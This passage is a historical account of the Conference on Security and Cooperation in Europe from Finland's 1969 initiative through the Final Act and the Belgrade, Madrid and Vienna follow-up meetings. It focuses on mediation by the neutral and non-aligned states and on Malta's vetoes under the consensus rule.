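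The Soviet Union had meanwhile moved away from the Finnish plan. In late September 1969 Soviet deputy foreign minister Vladimir Semyonov told the Poles that Moscow wanted to drop the preparatory meeting and open the conference in Helsinki by the middle of 1970. Jędrychowski was alarmed, because Moscow was also ready to leave recognition of borders off the agenda to get a quick conference. The Finns had insisted on preparation, which continued until the summer of 1973. Most of the delay came from the dispute over Germany, but Finland never adopted the Soviet timetable.

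On this evidence, Karjalainen's claim was half true. Moscow supplied the idea and pressed the Finns to act, but the Finns decided whom to address and made the conference conditional on Western consent. Those choices made their proposal much easier for NATO governments to consider than the Budapest Appeal.

### What Austria did

The Austrian government received similar requests and handled them more cautiously. In mid-April 1969 the Bulgarian leader, Todor Zhivkov, visited Vienna and told Chancellor Josef Klaus that Bulgaria would support Austria if it wanted to convene the conference. On 17 April a Soviet diplomat told the Austrian ambassador in Moscow that a neutral state like Austria should be "proactive". Graf-Steiner takes the timing as a sign that Zhivkov had coordinated his offer with the Soviets. Klaus thought Austria could call a conference only if both superpowers supported it.

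A few days after the Finnish memorandum, the Soviet diplomat told the ambassador he regretted that Finland, not Austria, had taken the initiative. The Austrians were quick to welcome the Finnish plan and later offered Vienna as a venue, which gave Moscow some leverage. In April 1970 the Politburo, the Soviet party's highest decision-making body, decided to make more active use of Austria's interest in hosting conferences and organisations "to influence Austria's policy". The Finnish offer did not free neutral states from this kind of pressure, since the Soviets could let both Helsinki and Vienna hope to host the conference.

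### From soundings to invitations

Ralph Enckell conducted many of Finland's soundings. In May 1969, as ambassador in Stockholm, he had dismissed a Swedish enquiry about a meeting for a limited number of states. By 1970 he was Finland's roving ambassador for European security. Hansard for 16 December 1970 records that he was in London about five weeks earlier. On 24 November the Finnish government proposed that the heads of foreign missions in Helsinki discuss the arrangements for a conference. The ambassadors were already there, so they could begin without their governments committing to anything larger.

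Western governments were still not ready. They insisted on full American and Canadian participation, which the British minister George Thomson said had been a British condition from the beginning (Hansard, 17 November 1969). Canadian officials were determined to avoid what they called "second class status". The Soviet Union was willing to accept both countries but wanted equal participation for East Germany in return.

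The German question was the harder obstacle. Hakkarainen's *A State of Peace in Europe* (2011) dates the first serious debate in Bonn about a conference to the spring of 1969, after the Budapest Appeal. NATO would agree to a conference only if there was progress over Germany. In 1970 West Germany signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland that dealt with existing borders, and in September 1971 the four wartime allies reached an agreement on Berlin. On 31 May 1972, NATO governments accepted Finland's offer to host preparatory talks (NATO, *Final Communiqué of the Ministerial Session of the North Atlantic Council*, 1972). The Berlin agreement entered into force three days later. The treaties did more to make the conference possible than Finnish diplomacy could, but by then Finland had an offer ready that neither alliance had rejected.

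### The talks at Dipoli

On 9 November 1972 the Finnish government invited the heads of mission to begin talks on the 22nd at Dipoli, a students' union building just outside Helsinki. Delegations sat in alphabetical order rather than by alliance. Under the rules they drew up there, states took part as sovereign equals and outside the military alliances, and decisions needed the consent of every state.

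The British ambassador, Thomas Elliott, whose report is in Bürgisser and Zala's collection, thought that the Soviets had misjudged this setting. They could count on regular support from only six of the 34 delegations. Soviet diplomats had to defend their domestic policies in detail against criticism from Liechtenstein in front of all their allies. The blocs still organised, even though states took part as equals. Elliott credited the West's success mainly to careful preparation within NATO and among the nine members of the European Community.

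The ambassadors had to turn a vague subject into an agenda. In January 1973 the Swiss delegation sorted all the proposals into a single document, and the delegates then grouped the subjects into four chapters, which they called baskets. After four rounds and 199 days, they adopted their recommendations on 8 June 1973. According to Hakkarainen, this twenty-page "Blue Book" became essential to the conference that followed, because it fixed the agenda, the structure and the rules of procedure.

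They also argued about where the conference should meet. Helsinki had been agreed for the opening, but Vienna, Geneva and Lausanne competed for the rest. Vienna dropped out after governments chose it in January 1973 for the troop talks, and on 29 May the delegates settled on Geneva for the main negotiations. Helsinki also got the closing stage. The Swiss therefore hosted the longest part of the conference, although they had been the most sceptical of the neutrals in 1969, when some of their diplomats feared "empty words and dangerous illusions", in the editors' summary.

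### Three stages

| Stage | Place | Dates | Who met and what they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Helsinki | 3–7 July 1973 | Foreign ministers adopted the Dipoli recommendations |
| II | Geneva | 18 September 1973 – 21 July 1975 | Diplomats drafted the Final Act |
| III | Helsinki | 30 July – 1 August 1975 | Leaders of 35 states gave speeches and signed it |

The first stage was mostly a formality, but it showed how far apart the two sides were. Gromyko complained to his Canadian counterpart, Mitchell Sharp, that Europe lived on a powder keg while others wanted to talk about visits to grandparents. He said wars did not start over marriages, visas or tourism. Sharp replied that a lasting peace needed human contact to break down mistrust.

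Delegates in Geneva wrote the agreement in committees, one for each of the three main baskets, and in smaller groups on particular subjects. In OSCE's *The Making of the Helsinki Final Act*, Vladimir Bilandzic, a member of the Yugoslav delegation, described how delegates put passages they could not agree on in brackets and moved on. At one point more of the text was inside brackets than outside. No passage was final until the whole text was agreed, so negotiators traded a sentence in one basket for a sentence in another, often over long coffee breaks. The neutral and non-aligned delegations drafted several of these compromises.

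The closing summit was a triumph for the Finns. Elliott reported that they had long felt like an almost forgotten nation in a corner of Europe, and for a few days they were at its centre.

### What the Final Act contained

The first basket of the Final Act covered security. It set out ten principles for relations between states, including the inviolability of frontiers, non-intervention and respect for human rights. It also contained modest military confidence-building measures. The second basket dealt with the economy, science, technology and the environment. The third covered family reunification and other human contacts, information, culture and education. A final part provided for follow-up meetings. The Final Act was a political commitment and not a treaty, so it did not legally bind its signatories.

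The former Polish delegate Adam Rotfeld told Swissinfo that Soviet leaders had wanted something close to a European peace treaty. They got the inviolability of frontiers and a summit to celebrate it, and according to Graf-Steiner, Brezhnev regarded the signing as the greatest diplomatic achievement in Soviet history. The Polish leadership was also satisfied, since border recognition had been its main aim from the start. Western governments had secured a clause allowing states to change frontiers peacefully and by agreement, which kept German reunification possible. They had also made the treatment of citizens a legitimate subject for East-West negotiation. But in August 1974 Kissinger told the new American president, Gerald Ford, that the United States had "never wanted" the conference and that the document was "meaningless". British diplomats were more satisfied a year later. They expected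 the Soviet leadership to exploit the Helsinki summit for propaganda, but thought Moscow had conceded a lot to get it.

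## How did the neutral and non-aligned group draft compromises?

The CSCE's consensus rule required wording that all 35 states could accept, and in Geneva diplomats from neutral and non-aligned countries increasingly took on the work of finding it. They continued to mediate at the follow-up meetings in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna, with very different results.

### Nine members or thirteen?

The N+N group had nine members: the neutral states Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland; the non-aligned states Yugoslavia, Malta and Cyprus; and the microstates Liechtenstein and San Marino. Gilde's study of the Belgrade meeting, *Keine neutralen Vermittler* ("Not Neutral Mediators", 2011), describes the four neutrals and Yugoslavia as the group's core.

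Some counts are higher because they include states that never joined the caucus. Hechenblaikner and Brait count thirteen neutral or non-aligned participants, which is all 35 minus the fifteen NATO and seven Warsaw Pact states. The extra four are Ireland, Spain, Monaco and the Holy See. Ireland belonged to the European Community and coordinated its policy there, and Spain joined NATO in 1982. Gilde counts eleven states outside both the alliances and the Community, adding only Spain and the Holy See to the nine. Dodis' *CSCE/Neutral and Non-Aligned*, an index entry from a Swiss archive of diplomatic documents, lists only seven members. It omits San Marino and, in what must be an oversight, Austria, which was one of the most active members.

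Yugoslavia wanted such a group because Tito, though he supported détente, feared that the superpowers would settle European questions between themselves at the expense of small states. Životić (2025) writes in *Yugoslavia, the Helsinki Process, and the Challenges of Collective Security in Europe* that Tito's diplomats wanted Yugoslavia, Malta and Cyprus to coordinate with the four neutrals, because otherwise all of them would have only a minor role at a conference between blocs. Eight non-bloc states were already acting as go-betweens at the preparatory talks near Helsinki in 1972–73. Životić works mainly from Yugoslav files, which may make Yugoslavia's part look larger than it was.

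The caucus took shape gradually during the Geneva negotiations of 1973–75. Its members agreed most easily on military questions, since small countries between two armed blocs all wanted warning of large manoeuvres. Gilde attributes the Final Act's document on confidence-building measures to their interest. At Belgrade in 1977, they coordinated from the first day.

### How the group worked

The neutrals gained some of their influence by drawing up the work programmes, which fixed how long delegates would discuss each subject and whether they would do so in the plenary or in committees. These timetables were politically sensitive because a committee on humanitarian questions that met for six weeks could examine a government's record much more closely than delegates could in a few plenary speeches.

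Members of the group also ran informal drafting groups. In February 1978 Switzerland coordinated the talks on the ten principles, Yugoslavia on military matters, Finland on the economy and Austria on humanitarian questions. Each coordinator could hear privately what each side might accept and then propose a text.

Where possible, the group built its texts from phrases that governments had already accepted. Its draft of December 1977 described respect for human rights as an essential basis for better relations between states. The wording came from a declaration that the Soviet Union and France had issued that June, so Soviet diplomats could hardly call it hostile. A passage on the role of organisations and individuals in détente drew on a proposal by NATO states.

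The group's most ambitious method was to offer both sides a set of concessions as a package. As with smaller compromises, neither bloc could easily propose such a package itself without weakening its official position.

A neutral delegation could also present as its own a compromise that others had negotiated. In July 1974 the talks in Geneva on humanitarian cooperation were stuck because the Soviet Union wanted to make every commitment subject to each country's own laws. Under the "package deal" that broke the deadlock, the Final Act's general principles would acknowledge a state's right to determine its laws, and the humanitarian chapter would refer to the principles as a whole, including the duty to respect international obligations. The Finnish delegation was told to present the text as Finnish. Gilde writes that Kissinger and Gromyko had negotiated it and that the Soviet embassy in Helsinki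 had passed it to President Kekkonen.

### The dashes of June 1977

The Final Act called for a meeting in Belgrade in 1977 to review how governments had carried it out. A preparatory meeting opened there on 15 June to settle the dates, agenda and procedures. The atmosphere was worse than in 1975. Dissidents in the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia had founded groups that cited the Final Act against their own governments, and the new American president, Jimmy Carter, had made human rights central to his foreign policy.

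Britain and the United States proposed an agenda with three items: a review of how states had carried out the Final Act, new proposals, and arrangements for further meetings. The Soviet delegation wanted a single item, copied from the Final Act, that called for an exchange of views "both on the implementation of the provisions of the Final Act" and on deepening relations, improving security and developing détente in future. Gilde thinks the Soviets wanted an unstructured debate that committed nobody to anything. Without separate time for the review, delegates could respond to a question about an imprisoned dissident by talking about future cooperation.

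On 20 June the head of the Austrian delegation, Franz Ceska, suggested making the first two Western items two halves of a single item. The N+N group turned this into a paper two days later. The paper copied the Soviet delegation's chosen passage from the Final Act word for word, but used dashes to set it out as two paragraphs, one about what governments had done and the other about the future. It also provided for a concluding document and for fixing the time and place of the next meeting.

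The Soviet delegation accepted these additions, which were not in its own proposal and would keep the CSCE going. It rejected the dashes because, although the words were exactly those it had asked for, the layout implied that delegates would discuss the past separately. Negotiators in Geneva had put disputed passages in brackets and moved on, but the Warsaw Pact delegations refused to do even that here.

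The talks started moving again on 30 June. The Swiss proposed hiding the problem in a longer agenda of ten items, most of them formalities, with the exchange of views as item eight. The Americans objected that this made the review look unimportant. The Austrians left the agenda aside and circulated a plan for committees on each part of the Final Act. At a lunch soon afterwards, the chief Soviet delegate, Yuli Vorontsov, told the Austrians that the Soviet Union could accept committees if the agenda kept the full wording of the Final Act. As a concession to the Americans, the passage could appear as two paragraphs, but without dashes.

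On 7 July the group presented a paper on all the open questions, built around this offer. The Americans refused to accept the agenda without the dashes, although by then no other NATO government supported them. The Soviet delegation could accept the group's layout, but the group had to defend it against the side the dashes had been meant to please.

### How the group lost the initiative

A larger dispute concerned when the main meeting would end. The Soviet Union wanted a fixed date so that it could wait out the criticism. The group's paper set a target of 15 December 1977 but provided for automatic weekly extensions until delegates had adopted a concluding document and arranged the next meeting. In practice, this left the end date open, although it looked like a concession to Moscow.

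Disagreement on this point crossed bloc lines. Denmark argued for a fixed end date despite a NATO decision against one, and West Germany also leaned towards one. Romania, a Warsaw Pact member, was among the strongest supporters of leaving the end date open, together with Yugoslavia, Austria and the United States. Switzerland officially opposed a fixed date but privately suggested to the other neutrals that committee work should stop on 3 December.

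The group officially tabled its paper on 15 July, and the Austrian foreign minister sent his delegation a telegram of congratulations. Ceska reported that NATO delegations were informally checking with the neutrals before making a proposal, to ask whether it would disturb the neutrals' plans. But the Warsaw Pact states still wanted changes, including a final deadline of 31 December.

A Swiss diplomat, Edouard Brunner, then tried to negotiate a compromise alone, sounding out Western and Eastern delegations without telling the rest of the group. He and the Swedes drafted a package, which he showed to the other members on 25 July. If the delegates had no concluding document by 15 December, they would meet for one more month from 16 January. They would also have to set the date and place of the next meeting before finishing. The Austrians objected that the Soviet Union could wait until February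 and avoid a concluding document. With Yugoslav help, they added the condition that the delegates also adopt a concluding document before finishing. The other members had doubts but gave their support because Sweden and Switzerland were ready to go ahead without them.

When the group presented the package on 26 July, it discovered that nobody had agreed to the text. Brunner had apparently shown each delegation only the parts that it would like. Ceska reported that the complete package caused general surprise. The Soviet delegation called it wholly unacceptable, and Western delegations were also unhappy with it. This account comes from Brunner's Austrian colleagues, who had reason to be annoyed with him, but Finnish telegrams also record the sharp Eastern reaction.

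The group played no decisive part after that day. The Spanish delegate Juan Luis Pan de Soraluce produced a new compromise on 29 July, based on the group's paper of 15 July, and the two blocs settled the remaining points directly. The meeting ended on 5 August. Its decisions appear in the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Belgrade Followup Meeting to the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe* (1978), a report by an American body made up mainly of members of Congress. Delegates would first review the past and then consider new proposals, though the phases could overlap. They would aim to finish by 22 December and could resume until mid-February, but they would not leave without a concluding document and a date for another meeting.

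The Soviet Union had therefore lost on nearly every point, including the separation marked by the dashes. Ceska noticed that Soviet diplomats had praised the neutrals lavishly while they hoped the group would help them get their way. Once they had given in on the main questions, they lost interest in the group.

### Belgrade: the draft of 1 February 1978

The group tabled comprehensive drafts at all three follow-up meetings. In each case other governments made the final compromises.

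| Meeting | The group's main drafts | Last steps to agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1977–78 | December 1977 and February 1978 | Denmark tabled a text for the European Community after informal agreement between the blocs | A short document with no new commitments of substance |
| Madrid, 1980–83 | December 1981 and March 1983 | Spain, as host, proposed a compromise on the remaining issues | A 38-page document |
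| Vienna, 1986–89 | May 1988 | The United States and Britain accepted a human rights conference in Moscow | A long document with new human rights procedures |

The main Belgrade meeting opened on 4 October 1977. Most members of the group arrived with their own projects. Austria had proposals on energy and transport that Chancellor Kreisky particularly wanted, but other delegations disliked their resemblance to Brezhnev's ideas. Switzerland was promoting a system for settling disputes and better conditions for journalists. Sweden and Yugoslavia wanted more confidence-building measures, and Finland hoped to host a conference on the environment. By the end of the year delegations had made more than 100 proposals, and the Soviet and American delegates were quarrelling openly about human rights. The group's members turned increasingly to saving the meeting as a whole.

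The group had trouble agreeing even on a general political statement. A draft was almost ready on 22 November, but three days later the Finnish delegation proposed a much warmer version, expressing satisfaction with how relations between the participating states had developed. The others found this unrealistic, and the Austrians suspected that a great power had prompted the Finns. Gilde finds that none had, though he thinks Soviet views indirectly inspired the proposal. Cyprus, part of which Turkish troops had occupied since 1974, wanted the text to mention cases in which states had not carried out the Final Act. The others feared that Warsaw Pact governments would take this as an attack on their human rights record. The final version expressed satisfaction that détente had continued "in spite of problems faced and difficulties encountered", and included Cyprus's point.

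The group presented this text on 9 December, without Malta. Western delegations praised it, and the Soviet Union accepted it as a basis for negotiation. On 19 December, negotiators settled a procedural dispute during a coffee break with a four-sentence statement. It declared the review of the past closed, as the Soviet delegation wanted, but allowed any delegation to make any speech in the plenary, so the Americans could continue to raise human rights cases.

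After the Christmas break the Soviet position hardened. On 17 January 1978 Vorontsov tabled a draft with no assessment of the review and almost no new measures, though it did propose another follow-up meeting, in Madrid in 1980. He told other delegations that he could add a little to the draft, but nothing on human rights, human contacts or confidence-building measures.

Yugoslavia and Austria wanted to respond quickly with a compromise, but Finland and Sweden warned against dramatising the situation and mediating too early. On 1 February the group circulated a sixteen-page "non-paper", an unofficial text that committed nobody. It covered all parts of the Final Act except the Mediterranean and the follow-up to the conference, and was meant to complement the December statement. It combined a compromise between the blocs with the group's own wishes, including the substance of its military proposals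 and its members' most important individual projects.

NATO governments welcomed the paper in principle but wanted a separate mention of human rights, on which the Americans insisted. Vorontsov praised some passages but rejected the sections on military matters, human contacts and information. Both sides nevertheless agreed to discuss the paper in the four informal groups, which began on 6 February. Two days later Vorontsov told the Finnish delegate Keijo Korhonen that the neutral and non-aligned group had taken the West's side in the ideological struggle. He said the Soviet Union would not accept even a list of the Final Act's ten principles, because one of them was respect for human rights and the Americans would use it to make new accusations. On 15 February he withdrew from the talks on humanitarian questions.

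France circulated a shorter draft the same day, although the Community's foreign ministers had just decided to keep supporting the N+N paper. The French text ended the N+N draft's chances by making it look like the maximum Western demand. The other NATO states tabled a more demanding text of their own on 21 February, too late to change that impression.

The group was also splitting. On 20 February it decided not to drop its demand for a substantial document yet, mainly for the sake of Yugoslavia, which as host feared a failed conference. But that same day Brunner told the plenary that such a document was unattainable. At Yugoslavia's request, the other members still helped write a shorter paper, which the group circulated on 23 February. Vorontsov said he could accept 95 per cent of it. The chief American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, replied that he could accept 99.5 per cent and lacked only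 a statement that the meeting had discussed human rights, which the Soviet delegation refused to concede.

On 27 February the head of the Swiss delegation told the group that its paper had failed. Delegates adopted the final text on 8 March, after Malta had delayed it by several days. It noted that delegates had exchanged views, that they disagreed and that they would meet again in Madrid. Its main political statements came from the group's December draft.

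### Madrid: two drafts and the Polish crisis

The Madrid meeting opened in November 1980, less than a year after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Western governments wanted new commitments on human rights. Both blocs wanted a further conference on military security, but disagreed about what it should do. According to the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *The Madrid CSCE Review Meeting* (1983), the West would not agree to progress on security without adequate progress on human rights, where the East was reluctant to make concessions. Twenty-two weeks of negotiation in 1981 over more than eighty proposals produced no agreement.

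In December 1981 the N+N group tabled a complete draft of the concluding document. On the 13th the Polish government imposed martial law and began to suppress Solidarity, the independent trade union. This ended any chance of finishing that month. When delegates met again in February 1982, Western foreign ministers came to Madrid to condemn the crackdown, and their delegations refused to discuss a text. The participants then suspended the drafting talks until November.

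When the delegates returned from the break, the NATO states proposed amendments to the group's draft rather than demanding a fresh start. The amendments took account of Poland, Afghanistan and the Eastern human rights record. The Warsaw Pact states agreed to negotiate on them, rejected many and offered small concessions on others.

In March 1983 the group produced a second draft, which provided for a meeting of experts on human rights and some improvements in reuniting divided families. It left out several Western proposals, most importantly a meeting of experts on human contacts, such as family visits and marriages across the East–West border. The American commission thought the draft especially weak on human rights. The commission's report gives the Western view, but the omissions suggest that this time the group had aimed closer to what Moscow might accept.

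On 17 June the Spanish prime minister split the remaining differences between the two sides and added the meeting on human contacts. He acted as host rather than as a neutral, since Spain had joined NATO a year earlier. The Soviet Union, which had firmly opposed such a meeting, unexpectedly gave way. On 15 July every state except Malta accepted the result, and Malta followed in September. The document went further than the Final Act on religious freedom and working conditions for journalists, and included the right to join trade unions. It also scheduled six meetings of experts, including one on human rights in Ottawa and one on human contacts in Bern.

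The Belgrade draft lasted less than three weeks, while the Madrid drafts took a year and a half to become an agreement. In Madrid, both sides needed a common document to get what they wanted, because the planned security conference depended on it. The Soviet Union had much less to gain in Belgrade, where Vorontsov said he could manage with a three-line communiqué.

### Vienna: the draft of 1988

By the time the Vienna meeting opened in November 1986, Gorbachev had begun the reforms that Hechenblaikner and Brait associate with the changed political climate. The Soviet delegation arrived with a proposal to hold a human rights conference in Moscow, which would have been hard to imagine at the Belgrade meeting.

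In May 1988 the group tabled a draft concluding document, although its members disagreed about disarmament. The delegates negotiated for another eight months before reaching agreement in January 1989. One of the last obstacles was a proposed conference in Moscow, which the United States and Britain did not accept until the beginning of January because they were waiting for evidence that Soviet practice was improving. The group could offer wording for the conference, but it had no control over the release of political prisoners or over Washington's judgment of whether enough had been freed.

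The final document gave any participating state the right to ask another for information about a human rights case, request a bilateral meeting on it and inform the other participants. It also scheduled conferences on human rights in Paris, Copenhagen and Moscow. Eleven years earlier the Soviet delegation had refused to let the group list the principle of respect for human rights, and the change was due much more to Soviet policy than to better drafting.

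### Catalysts or Western partisans?

Historians agree that the group mattered. Peter and Wentker (2012), in *Die KSZE im Ost-West-Konflikt*, describe the neutrals as midwives of the conference and important mediators in what followed. Thomas Fischer calls the N+N states "catalysts" of the CSCE process in the title of an essay on the years 1972 to 1983. Gilde credits the group with much of the success of 1975 and with nearly all the important compromises at the Belgrade preparatory meeting, although the title of his article sounds like a rejection of this view.

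Fischer and Gilde disagree mainly about why the group's draft of February 1978 failed. In Gilde's summary, Fischer holds that it was too Western, and that France's attempt to find a middle position between the group and the Soviet Union confirms this. Gilde answers that the French president wanted a foreign policy success before the elections of March 1978 and acted against his allies' wishes. He blames Soviet inflexibility and Western disunity for the failure. The Americans had written a thirty-page draft in January, but their allies persuaded them not to submit it. Had they submitted it, the group's sixteen-page draft would have looked like a compromise, as intended.

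Some good evidence supports Fischer. Vorontsov complained of this Western bias, and the American commission observed that many neutral states largely shared Western aims for the meeting. Gilde does not dispute the bias, writing that all the members except communist Yugoslavia were as Western in their politics and economies as the NATO countries, and never hid it. But they held the same views in Geneva, Madrid and Vienna, where their mediation succeeded, so the bias alone cannot explain the failure in Belgrade. In his view, the difference between them and NATO was psychological, because each bloc found it easier to accept a third party's proposal than its opponent's. This helped only if both sides wanted a compromise.

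In this case there is independent evidence that the superpowers were unwilling to compromise, which a failed draft alone would not prove. In January 1978, before the group circulated its paper, Vorontsov had already said he would not accept human rights, human contacts or confidence-building measures as subjects. A less Western draft could have satisfied him only by leaving them out, and the Americans would then have refused it. The group's draft of March 1983 suggests the same thing. It asked less of the Soviet Union, and the West held out for more until Moscow gave way.

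Gilde's explanation is therefore the stronger one for Belgrade, but it still makes the group partly responsible for its own difficulties. The group filled its February paper with its members' favourite projects, and Brunner broke with the group at both Belgrade meetings. Gilde agrees with Fischer that the group lost its cohesion in Geneva "just when it mattered most", and finds that the same thing happened twice in Belgrade. Towards the end of a negotiation, each member had to decide whether it still preferred a better text to a quick agreement, and Yugoslavia, Switzerland and Austria did not all choose the same way.

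## What happened when Malta withheld its consent?

In the CSCE, one government's objection could block a text that the other 34 accepted. Malta, an island state of about 300,000 people, used this power most notably in 1975 and 1983, and kept both superpowers waiting.

### The rule of 1973

The consensus rule comes from the recommendations that the ambassadors adopted at Dipoli in June 1973 (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). The ambassadors defined consensus as "the absence of any objection" that a representative submitted "as constituting an obstacle" to the decision.

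The conference decided by consensus. A majority vote would have let the other 34 states overrule Malta, while strict unanimity would have required all 35 to say yes, so an abstention could have prevented a decision. Consensus was easier to reach than unanimity because a government that disliked a text could keep quiet, or ask the conference to register a formal reservation or its own interpretation, and let the decision pass. It could block a decision only by declaring its objection an obstacle to it.

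An objection had the same effect regardless of the size of the state that made it. Malta paid 0.20 per cent of the conference's costs, while the United States and the Soviet Union each paid 8.80 per cent. The larger states could not vote to remove the power to object, since changing the rules of procedure also required consensus. Setting the date of the closing summit required consensus too, which gave Malta its first opportunity to object.

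### The date of the Helsinki summit, July 1975

By July 1975 the delegates in Geneva had almost finished the Final Act, and Canada proposed opening the summit on 30 July. Malta's prime minister, Dom Mintoff, would not agree to the date until he had stronger wording on the Mediterranean. His government argued that Europe could not be secure unless the Mediterranean was also secure, and that détente should extend there.

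On the evening of 10 July, Kissinger and Gromyko had dinner at the Soviet mission in Geneva while their aides brought in news from the conference. According to the White House memorandum, Mintoff had told the Finnish foreign minister at seven o'clock that he would make no problem. Later, the Maltese delegate, Kingswell, announced that Malta would not answer until eleven the next morning and would probably want substantive changes. The Finns, who had less than three weeks to prepare a summit, thought Malta was trying to wreck it.

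The head of the Soviet delegation, Anatoly Kovalev, arrived to report that all the others regarded this as blackmail. His delegation had already suggested a "consensus-minus-one", which would have let the conference decide without Malta, but the Italians had rejected it. Kovalev now described a second plan, which interested the Finns. If Malta still objected at the next meeting, the other 34 delegations would leave the hall and individually hand the Canadian proposal to the Finnish chairman. He thought this would not break the consensus rule, because states could do as they liked outside the hall.

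Gromyko supported the plan, saying that principle should serve policy. Kissinger refused because he expected many Western governments to treat it as a matter of principle. The chief American delegate, Albert Sherer, also warned that some small countries would naturally side with Malta against what looked like pressure from the great powers. Some delegations thought there had been a communication problem, since Mintoff was "off on the beach or riding somewhere".

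Kissinger had few other ways to pressure Malta. He decided against writing to Mintoff, fearing a letter would inflate Mintoff's ego, and instead told reporters in his hotel lobby that the United States supported the 30 July date and that only Malta had not joined the consensus. Gromyko suspected that another power was behind Mintoff. Kissinger disagreed: "I think his strength is that he's doing it on his own." A patron would have had other interests that the superpowers could bargain over.

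The next morning Malta accepted the date on one condition. The draft already said that the participating states would continue their contacts with Mediterranean countries outside the conference. Malta wanted to add "reducing armed forces in the region" to the purposes of these contacts. When Kissinger told Gromyko he assumed that the Soviets would not use the phrase to call for disarmament or a nuclear-free zone, Gromyko laughed and said, "Nothing."

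The superpowers were ready to accept the phrase, but NATO members Italy, France, Turkey, Britain and West Germany all reacted negatively at first. The State Department's account describes a plan for the West Germans to persuade Mintoff to withdraw the phrase. They dropped this plan when the French began to soften, apparently because Arab governments were praising Mintoff and Paris did not want to damage its relations with them. The allies then considered a weaker formula, which the Romanian foreign minister would recommend to Mintoff. On 12 July the British foreign secretary, James Callaghan, told Kissinger that Mintoff would "make something of it, but it means nothing". Later that day the NATO delegations agreed to accept the Maltese wording as it stood.

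Malta held out for only a few days and secured the phrase on armed forces. The hurried negotiations of 10 and 11 July had also produced two new paragraphs on continuing contacts over Mediterranean security, which American diplomats called "not entirely innocuous".

Callaghan was largely right about the phrase. Kissinger had told Sherer to explain to the allies that it committed them only to a dialogue and that the United States had no intention of reducing its forces. The chronology of CSCE meetings up to 1990 in *The Helsinki Process* (Fry, 1993) includes three on the Mediterranean, in Valletta, Venice and Palma de Mallorca, but no negotiations on armed forces there. Malta had kept the Mediterranean on the agenda without changing either superpower's military policy.

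### From Belgrade to Madrid

Malta tried again at the end of the Belgrade meeting in 1978. Its delegate threatened to veto the next follow-up meeting unless the conference set up a special committee on the Mediterranean, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Maltese threat delays end of East-West talks*. NZPA-Reuter's *Malta puts new line* (1978) reports that Malta then offered to drop the demand if the other states assured it that they would discuss Mediterranean security in Madrid.

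On 15 July 1983, after more than two and a half years of negotiation in Madrid, every state except Malta accepted the concluding document. Malta wanted a special meeting on Mediterranean security. Most of the others opposed this because they feared that Middle East disputes, which were outside the scope of the CSCE, would dominate it. On 27 July a British minister told the House of Lords that 34 of the 35 states had agreed on the text, but that the consensus needed to end the meeting was still missing (Hansard's *Madrid Conference on Helsinki Agreement*).

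The delay threatened the timetable that both blocs had just negotiated. Preparatory talks for the Stockholm conference on military confidence-building were due to begin in Helsinki on 25 October. The other 34 governments therefore decided to go ahead without Malta, which Western governments had been unwilling to do in 1975. According to the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, they would hold the closing meeting of foreign ministers and carry out the document they had provisionally agreed. Fry goes further, writing that the ministers would have met to adopt it. Adopting it over Malta's objection would have broken the consensus rule, whereas carrying it out would only have bypassed the rule, because any government could voluntarily follow a document that had no legal force.

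On 6 September, 53 days after the others had agreed, Malta suddenly accepted a Swedish compromise that dropped the security meeting but allowed it to launch initiatives. The other states would have to approve these before anything came of them, and Malta could have made such proposals anyway. According to both American accounts, Malta changed its mind mainly because of the decision to proceed without it.

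Malta got some of what it wanted. In the CSCE's *Concluding Document of the Madrid Meeting 1980* (1983), the states agreed to "study further the possibility" of special meetings of Mediterranean states on security and cooperation. They also took note of Malta's declaration that it was neutral and non-aligned, and called on all states to respect that declaration. Some of this wording may have been in the draft before 15 July. The detailed plan for a ten-day seminar in Venice in October 1984 was probably part of the final settlement, since it is dated 6 September and Fry describes the seminar as a substitute for the meeting Malta had wanted. The seminar had study groups on economics, science and culture, but none on security.

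### Abuse, or the price of the rule?

Malta's critics thought it was abusing the procedure. Gromyko called its conduct in 1975 "a real travesty", and the American commission wrote in 1983 of its "obstinate refusal". In both years Malta waited until the others were almost finished, when delay would harm them most. In 1975 it also used the date of a summit to win a point about the Mediterranean that had little to do with that date.

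But larger states had used the same tactics in Madrid, where Western delegations stopped negotiating because of events in Poland and the Soviet Union long resisted a meeting on human contacts. Malta was conspicuous because it stood alone. The larger states had allies who shared the blame, and their demands concerned subjects that everyone considered important.

Malta's interest in the Mediterranean was also genuine, and other states shared it. According to a 1975 American briefing paper held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Cyprus and Yugoslavia joined Malta in asking the conference to consider the interests of states outside it. The paper treats such requests, like Romania's concern for developing countries, as a normal part of building a consensus.

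The main defence of the consensus rule is that it made every government responsible for the result. Neither the Final Act nor the Madrid document was legally binding, so a government that had lost a vote on human rights could have said that the text did not apply to it. This mattered most for the Soviet Union, because the Warsaw Pact had only seven of the 35 participants and could have lost many votes. The American commission, though irritated with Malta, valued the Madrid and Helsinki texts as "undisputed standards" by which all 35 signatories had agreed to be judged. Dissidents could also quote the texts against their governments, because those governments had agreed to them.

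Malta's delays were small compared with that benefit. They lasted a few days in 1975, after nearly two years of drafting in Geneva, and less than eight weeks in 1983, after a much longer negotiation in Madrid. The charge of abuse is stronger for 1983, when Malta demanded a new meeting that most states did not want. In 1975 it asked to add a few words to a text that was still under negotiation, and the other states could accept them.

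### Consensus minus one

The phrase that Soviet diplomats had used in Geneva came back into use in January 1992, during the wars that broke up Yugoslavia. The foreign ministers, meeting in Prague, decided that the CSCE could act without a government's agreement if that government was responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments. The Prague Document (CSCE, 1992) allows only political declarations and other political steps that apply outside that state's territory.

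This exception removes the veto only from a government accused of serious wrongdoing, so it would not have helped against Malta, which had violated no commitment by refusing to agree. It also allows the other states to disregard only the accused government, so a single ally of that government can still block action.

The participating states have used this exception to consensus once, to suspend Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, in July 1992. The country did not return until 7 November 2000, according to the OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State*. In a protest that the United Nations circulated in 1992, the Yugoslav government argued that the absolute application of consensus had distinguished the CSCE from other institutions, and complained that the CSCE was turning into a forum for "accusations and punishment". Yugoslavia had an obvious interest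 in saying so, but it had also identified the drawback of the exception, which is that a suspended government no longer shares responsibility for what the others decide.

### The veto in the OSCE

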